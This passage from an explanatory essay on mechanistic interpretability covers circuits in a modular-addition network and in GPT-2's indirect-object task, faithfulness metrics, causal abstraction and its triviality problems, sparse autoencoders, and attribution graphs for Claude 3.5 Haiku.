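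The researchers also removed each of the five frequencies from the output in turn. Each removal clearly raised the network's loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. They then replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change accuracy.

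Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. This confirms that the network doesn't need the rest, but it also means that the trained network does something that the algorithm leaves out and that makes the network's answers slightly worse. This omission hardly matters here, since the loss was already about 0.0000002, but similar omissions matter more in GPT-2.

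The account also explains the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training, and found that it began switching to them after about 1,400 passes, long before it could answer new pairs. The jump came after about 9,400 passes, when a training rule that favours small weights was removing the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the accuracy on new pairs would have concluded that the network learned to add all at once.

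### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes ordinary English sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They tested the model, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, on sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

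A simple procedure would be enough: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To find out whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It changes what one head contributes directly to chosen later parts but leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, in which no name is the obvious answer. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (A head "attends" to a word when it gives the activation there a large weight.)

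| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", find the word after the first "John" and pass on the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | At the last word, use these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
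| Name mover | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

Several tests support these descriptions. The three name movers give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

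Wang and colleagues also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' output with output from sentences that gave a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The heads therefore seem to pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it was.

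### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the 26 heads were the right ones, so they defined F(C) as the average logit difference when they ablated every head outside a circuit C. M is the whole model, K is any set of parts of the circuit, and v is a single part. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K.
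- **Minimality:** for every v, there is some K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

Completeness is necessary because a model may contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds one of them has a faithful circuit but only half of the explanation. Removing that circuit would reveal the mistake, because the model would still produce the behaviour.

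The 26 heads were fairly faithful, achieving 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, did about as well, so faithfulness was not enough to choose between the two. The full circuit passed the minimality test, though some parts changed the logit difference by little more than 1 per cent of its original value. It passed easier tests of completeness but failed the hardest, in which Wang and colleagues searched for the sets K that produced the largest gaps. They found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

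Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the circuit's heads behave on them in ways their account doesn't cover.

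### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish several claims that are easily confused. Information can be present in an activation without the model using it. Researchers can show that a part is causally relevant, because changing it changes the output, without knowing its role, meaning the operation it performs. Knowing the roles does not establish how they depend on one another, or which of these findings hold in other models or conditions. Hu and colleagues add that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and that the choice of parts, such as attention heads or the features that sparse autoencoders produce, is itself a hypothesis.

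The invented result for head A shows that A affects the behaviour, but not how. A might copy the number of "keys" to a later word, or it might control another head that does. The evidence about the name movers goes further, because Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads copy and tested this separately from the patching that had found them. Their evidence for some other roles is weaker, since they left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time and don't know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In the adding network, a formula describes what most neurons do, and the network works almost equally well when the formula replaces them.

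Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches as a warning. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain immediately disrupts its song, which suggests that the region is necessary for singing. Yet the song recovers after permanent damage to that region, so the bird can apparently sing without it. Silencing the region seems to disrupt other regions too, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region does.

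### When other parts compensate

GPT-2 small compensates for disabled attention heads within a single run. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. Based on that ablation alone, the name movers would have seemed almost irrelevant.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared an attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later steps have made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

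Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a rescaling step rather than a backup part. Before computing logits, these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the models divide by a smaller number, which enlarges the other parts' contributions.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled whole attention layers, other layers compensated. It asks which layer is responsible for the output, the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates. The answer depends on what one wants to explain. The name movers are part of the explanation for why the intact model wrote "Mary". As with the hospital's generator, researchers can show this by intervention only if they hold the backup heads at their normal activations.

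### When the method changes the result

The 87 per cent faithfulness score also depends on testing choices that have little to do with GPT-2. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. The score fell when they took replacement activations from single sentences instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated at every word position, whereas the original test had distinguished the positions that the circuit specifies.

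Ablating the connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the circuit's faithfulness score well above 100 per cent for the typical sentence, even though the circuit specifies connections. Calculating a percentage for each sentence before averaging also raised the score. Scores varied enormously between sentences, so a circuit can match the model on average and still match it poorly on many sentences.

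Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights from a short program. The transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing the signal on that connection with the signal from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but replacing it with zero makes the network fail. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the second method but not the first. Similarly, when researchers ablate parts of GPT-2 by substituting signals from other sentences about people, the model still predicts a name, so the circuit explains only which name it predicts.

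The method also affects which heads researchers find. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2's heads one at a time and detected only one of the three name movers. They found both negative name movers when they measured logit differences, but only one when they measured probabilities and swapped the names to create the altered sentence. When they added random noise to the repeated name instead, a head that normally helps the model seemed to hurt it. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that real sentences never produce. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so these variations are better evidence that patching misses parts of a circuit than that it identifies false ones.

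### The model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). When the model chose the right name, the circuit chose the same name 99.5 per cent of the time. When the model chose the wrong name, the circuit did so only 15.2 per cent of the time and otherwise gave the right answer. The model is wrong on fewer than one sentence in a hundred, so an average score hides these mismatches almost completely.

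They then searched for heads that Wang and colleagues had left out. Adding 63 of them, each at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of reproduced errors from 14 to 75 per cent on new sentences and hardly affected the right answers. Random additions of the same kind raised the share to 41 per cent at most.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. The procedure "discard the name that occurs twice" is the same whether John gives Mary a bone or a snack. It describes how the model succeeds, but the model's choice also depends on the object. Zhang and colleagues did not find out what about the object affects the choice.

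### Does the same circuit recur?

Tigges and colleagues tracked how Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights perform the indirect-object task over the course of training. Individual heads changed roles. In one small model, a head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. The overall procedure, in which name movers depend on S-inhibition heads, stayed much the same and was similar in larger models. However, the smallest model that learned the task had no duplicate token heads, and a class of heads that lowers the right name's logit in GPT-2 lowers the wrong name's in Pythia.

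This favours describing the mechanism by the roles its heads play, since a list of particular heads would soon be out of date. But the roles may be specific to one kind of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different versions of the task. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences that name the indirect object first scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 on sentences that name the subject first. A circuit found on subject-first sentences scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two kinds.

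How much the circuits for two tasks overlap depends on how similar the tasks are. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports considerable overlap between the indirect-object circuit and one that picks the right answer from a list of coloured objects. Preliminary work found almost no overlap with tasks such as naming a country's capital. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a toy model needs only two heads for a purely symbolic version of the indirect-object task, so the 26 heads are specific to GPT-2 small rather than required by the task.

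Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same trigonometric method in networks with different numbers of layers, clock sizes and amounts of training data. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it even in a network that generates an image of the answer. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add by an algorithm that doesn't use these identities.

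### How far the two circuits explain

On Woodward's account, both results are explanations because they describe how the output would change if particular parts of the model changed. They hold over different ranges of inputs. The adding network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. The indirect-object circuit covers sentences from 15 templates, and its predictions become unreliable when a name appears an extra time or the model makes a mistake.

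The mechanistic account is more demanding. The explanation of the adding network comes close to satisfying it, because it runs from the input numbers to the logits and only 79 neurons lack a good formula. The account of GPT-2 has a large gap, because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Disabling any single feedforward network after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these together left the model unable to do the task. They must contribute something essential that the circuit does not explain.

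Both accounts also depend on matching a short procedure to a network, and more than one procedure may match the same network. Finding the parts that matter rules out some procedures but does not settle which one the network uses. Even a perfect match would explain only the network, not how people do the same task. People can add hours on a clock, for example, but presumably don't multiply cosines to do it, as the network does.

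## Whether a model runs a particular algorithm

People attribute an algorithm to GPT-2 when they say that it discards the name that occurs twice, or that it determines whether the subject is singular or plural and then chooses a verb to match. Such a claim is about what happens between input and output, and causal abstraction is a theory of what would make it true.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

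Researchers first write the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. In the agreement algorithm, one function computes the variable "number of the subject" from the words, and another computes the verb from that number. In a network, each neuron can be a variable. An intervention overrides a variable's function and fixes its value.

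An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it has on a different input. Suppose we run the agreement algorithm on "The key to the cabinet", called the base, but take the number of the subject from "The keys to the cabinet", called the source. The algorithm now gives "are". Activation patching does the same thing to a network. To compare the two, we need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the map can translate,

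translation of (the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under the translation of i

So the algorithm and the model must match under interventions as well as in normal operation. The algorithm may leave out detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to assembly code, which describes precisely what a computer's hardware does without mentioning every bit of memory.

### A network small enough to check by hand

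Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces do, because the objects within each pair are the same. A diamond with a square and a smile with a frown also do, because the objects within each pair are different. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not.

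The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is the corresponding variable for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and uses the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
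h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Its second layer computes

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

and its output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄. It doesn't use the second layer.

Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1), where the first pair differs and the second matches, and the source input is (0, 0, 1, 0), where the second pair differs. The intervention copies the values of h₃ and h₄ from the source run into the base run.

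| | Ordinary run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ to h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| k₁ to k₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 |
| Network's answer | no | yes |
| B₁, B₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes |

The answer after the swap is wrong for the base input, whose second pair still matches, but it is the answer the algorithm gives when B₂ has the wrong value. This is misrepresentation in Harding's sense. Every other swap also gives the same answer as the algorithm, because the second layer depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it differs.

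The last two output weights must be negative. With +0.99, two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98, so the network's answer would be "no" when it should be "yes". Copies of the article that omit the minus signs have a misprint.

### Looking for variables in rotated activations

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. A variable is often spread over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

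h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for the first input. With (0, 1) as the base, h₂ is 0.94. The source (1, 1) gives an h₁ of 0.60. Combining them gives 1.54, so the network answers "false", although an algorithm that took its first input from the source would answer "true".

The pair (h₁, h₂) is the two inputs rotated by 20°, so rotating it back recovers x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first of these and then undo that step, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

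Here we knew the angle. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation for a trained network:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many rotated dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, and rotate back.
3. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output under the same swap.
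4. Adjust the rotation slightly to make them agree more often, and repeat.

The network's weights never change. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer to compare two pairs. With the two-variable algorithm, a rotation of the first layer scored 100 per cent, whereas matching the variables directly to groups of neurons scored at most 73 per cent. The method can also reject an algorithm that gives all the right outputs. One that stores only the first object and leaves the rest to the last step scored 52 per cent, about what guessing would give.

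A perfect score can still mislead. The same researchers studied BERT on the task of deciding whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, where the two differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other scored 100 per cent. But they could separate out the identity of a word almost perfectly within the dimensions that supposedly held this relation. BERT was apparently storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed their relation. In the network that compared pairs, a similar search for the identity of the first object scored only 51 per cent, which is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

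### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

A rotation is a linear map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if any reversible map will do. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
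2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with room to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that gives the right outputs for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map, as long as the interventions are interchange interventions. The theorem doesn't apply if the network writes "are" and the algorithm writes "is" for the same input.

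The proof builds the map in two stages. The first gives every activation that actually occurs its own code number in each translated dimension. This is possible because those activations can be listed, and there are more real numbers than any list can hold. A single dimension then identifies the whole input, and so determines every variable of the algorithm. The second stage handles swaps, where copying one dimension from a source produces a mixture of codes that no ordinary input produces. For each new mixture, we work out the algorithm's answer and pair the mixture with an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. Such an activation is always available, by condition 3 and because small changes to an activation need not change the answer.

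The map is therefore an enormous lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to produce each answer when someone puts it in a state that leads to that answer.

### What the experiments found

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from examples, using reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one variable, which records whether the giver in the second clause is the first or second person named. The learned maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy in untrained, randomly initialised models.

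This result doesn't follow from the theorem, because an untrained model can't do the task and so fails condition 5. It shows that maps of this kind can be learned from a limited set of sentences and then work on other sentences, which the theorem leaves open. Presumably the map had learned to detect the order of the names and push the model towards the right name.

The theorem also implies that there are maps the researchers could not find. On the task of comparing pairs, the algorithm that only stores the first object should fit a trained network as well as any other, but the learned maps scored about 50 per cent. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but did no better than 55 per cent on a training set of 1.28 million, probably because they were too small to represent such a complicated map.

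### An old argument about rocks

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that computation becomes trivial if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like. For example, a rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states during the day. If we label them, in order, with the states that a program goes through, the rock counts as running the program.

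The usual response is that the rock matches only one run, whereas a system that really computes would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different. David Chalmers added that separate variables in the computation need separate parts in the system. Causal abstraction includes both requirements. The theorem holds despite them, so Geiger, Harding and Icard read it as a stronger triviality argument. In both cases, the match we wanted to attribute to the system comes from the labelling.

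Labelling a rock gives nobody any control over it, but someone with one of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' maps could set the variable, translate back, and reliably change the network's answer. On Woodward's account, that kind of control is most of what an explanation needs, so his account doesn't obviously exclude these maps.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't hold an arbitrary lookup table, and there is some reason to think it matches how networks store information. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later parts of the network can easily use a property encoded as a direction.

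Sutter, Minder and colleagues provide a good test of this reply. The formulas

(a and b) or (b and c)
b and (a or c)

always have the same value, but one suggests computing "a and b" along the way, and the other "a or c". The researchers trained some networks to use the intermediate steps of the first formula and others to use those of the second, so they knew which algorithm each network ran. Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the right algorithm in the layers that mattered, and about 75 or 65 per cent for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

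This favours linear maps, but training had forced the networks to keep each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map was bound to find it. Linear maps may fail on other networks. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, store symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but researchers who mostly search with linear methods would be unlikely to find one. Linear maps can also seem to fail because researchers chose the variables poorly, as happened with the Othello model.

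Linear maps can also find algorithms that a model doesn't run. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in English, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, but a linear map can still make it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

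Some invented figures show how. Write an activation as (gender, number), where a man is −1, a woman is +1, and the model writes "are" if the second figure is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), and the model writes "is" after both. Now swap only what lies along the diagonal between the two axes, taking the man as base and the woman as source. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the result is

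(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The model writes "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". An algorithm that gives women plural verbs would therefore match the result of every swap between a man and a woman. Swapping along the diagonal turns a difference in gender into a change along the direction that controls the verb, although the model itself never connects the two.

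Testing the model on ordinary sentences would show that this particular algorithm is false, because the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" when nobody intervenes. But such tests would miss a false algorithm whose normal outputs are all correct. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in experiments on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their definition requires the two directions to work independently in the model, which they admit is hard to define precisely in a deep network. Even so, their results show that a high score from a linear map doesn't establish that the model uses the variable.

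### Preferring simple maps

Instead of banning non-linear maps, we could penalize them for complexity. This is attractive because Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the maps needed to score well became simpler as a model learned. They followed a Pythia model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex maps scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Simpler non-linear maps did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

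It is hard to decide how to weigh accuracy against complexity. If a rotation scores 90 per cent and a small neural network scores 99, it isn't clear whether the model runs the algorithm. Researchers studying probes faced the same problem and developed several ways to measure complexity, but no agreed way to weigh it against accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing, but concede that they can't justify the intuition formally.

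A preference for simplicity is useful because it rules out giant lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out every suspicious case. The diagonal that connects gender with verbs is a single direction, as simple as a genuine direction for number. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a suspicious circuit for comparing pairs. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another, D₂, holds the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The circuit has no variable for the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂, so under this very short translation the circuit counts as a case of the two-variable algorithm, though many people would deny that it runs that algorithm.

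### Asking for predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm. They think a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, and that we should judge a claim about an algorithm by whether it helps us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't studied. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. A child who had worked out the answer from all four objects at once would have no separate judgement about the arrows to compare.

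This turns Woodward's point about the range of a relationship into a test, which has some experimental support. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

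The indirect-object experiments give clearer evidence. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on an entirely different set, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100 per cent and linear maps did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models had apparently depended on testing with names used to train the maps. This is the only reply so far that separates the trained model from the untrained one without assuming in advance how models encode information.

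But the new inputs have to be ones for which the rival explanations predict different results, and finding them requires some idea of what the rivals are. New sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the untrained model. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers, and non-linear maps still scored almost perfectly for the algorithm that the network had not been trained to use. The gender direction would probably pass a test on new nouns too, since "queen" and "actress" presumably lie on the same side as "woman".

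Geiger, Harding and Icard's position also has a drawback. If almost every network implements almost every suitable algorithm, we learn very little from the claim that a model runs algorithm A until someone specifies how the network encodes A's variables and which new cases the claim covers. That seems acceptable, because an engineer or a linguist would want to know those things anyway. But an interchange score reported without them isn't an explanation.

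### More than one right answer

The theorem concerns maps that nobody would choose, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found competing explanations in networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could pass them in different parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related theoretical point, that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each variable is.

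Two algorithms that score equally well on a network do not always conflict. In a larger network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained to compare pairs, the algorithm with variables for both pairs scored 99 per cent, and so did one with a variable for the first pair only. Both can be true, because the shorter algorithm is the longer one with a detail left out.

Real rivals are harder to deal with. An intervention may not decide between them, because each algorithm comes with its own alignment map. "Set this variable to 1" is therefore a different physical change to the network under each algorithm, and both predictions can come true. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network has a unique ur-explanation, at least if passing interchange tests is enough to be one. They can answer that an explanation must also follow the network's own intermediate steps, but then they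 need a reason to prefer one way of reading those steps over another.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to tell whether two models work in the same way than to say what that way is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so they sample variants of one model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. Then they test whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

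To test this, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four programs sort the list first and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each program. Transformers that shared a program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also reflected how similar different programs were.

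On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use somewhat different circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

The method still has some of the earlier problems. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one model's activations into another's, so it could miss a shared algorithm that two models encode in different non-linear ways. It also relies on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. This is doubtful for GPT-2 small, since the published circuit leaves out heads that affect the model's mistakes. If some of the altered parts matter, a "variant" may no longer work the same way as the original.

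## How much of a large model can be explained, and how simply

Wang and colleagues used 26 attention heads to describe how GPT-2 small picks a name, and later work found dozens more heads that affect the model's mistakes. The largest language models now have thousands of times as many weights as GPT-2 small. An explanation of one of these models has to be faithful to what it computes and short enough for a person to grasp. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a copy of the weights is faithful and "it predicts the next token" is short.

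### More features than neurons

Attention heads and whole feedforward networks are awkward units for explaining a large model, because each does many unrelated jobs. Many single neurons also respond to things with no apparent connection. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this account, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

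As an invented example, suppose a network has two neurons and three features, with directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both are read at half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The method therefore works only if features seldom occur together. This is plausible for text, since any one sentence mentions very few of the things a model can represent. But neither neuron stands for a single feature, and the first is used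 for all three.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover the directions. An autoencoder takes an activation x, computes a strength f for each of n features, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts W, b and the directions, each kept at length 1, to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors, and the second favours using few features at a time. Researchers choose λ and n, which is usually far larger than the number of neurons. Afterwards they label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

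The penalty also influences what counts as a feature. If the first two features in the example often occur together, the autoencoder can represent (0.5, 0.87) as d₁ + d₂, with a penalty of 2λ. If it has room for a fourth direction that stands for the combination, the penalty is only λ. An autoencoder may therefore find a narrow combined feature even if the network handles the two separately.

The rebuilt activations also lose information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when later layers receive x̂ instead of x, even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but replied that this conversion into computing power is hard to get right.

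### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

Finding features doesn't show how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to follow features from layer to layer in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's feedforward networks. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the feedforward networks in that layer and all later ones. Replacing the feedforward networks with these features gives a "replacement model" with more readable parts.

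For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The result matches the original's output exactly, though only because the error nodes guarantee it. Features now affect one another in a simple way:

effect of feature s on feature t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

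If the sum of the effects on t passes a threshold, it determines how active t is. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the next token.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

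The graph contains both kinds of path. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two lines meet at "say Austin". A direct arrow also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". (The names are the researchers' labels for groups of features that they assembled by hand.)

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

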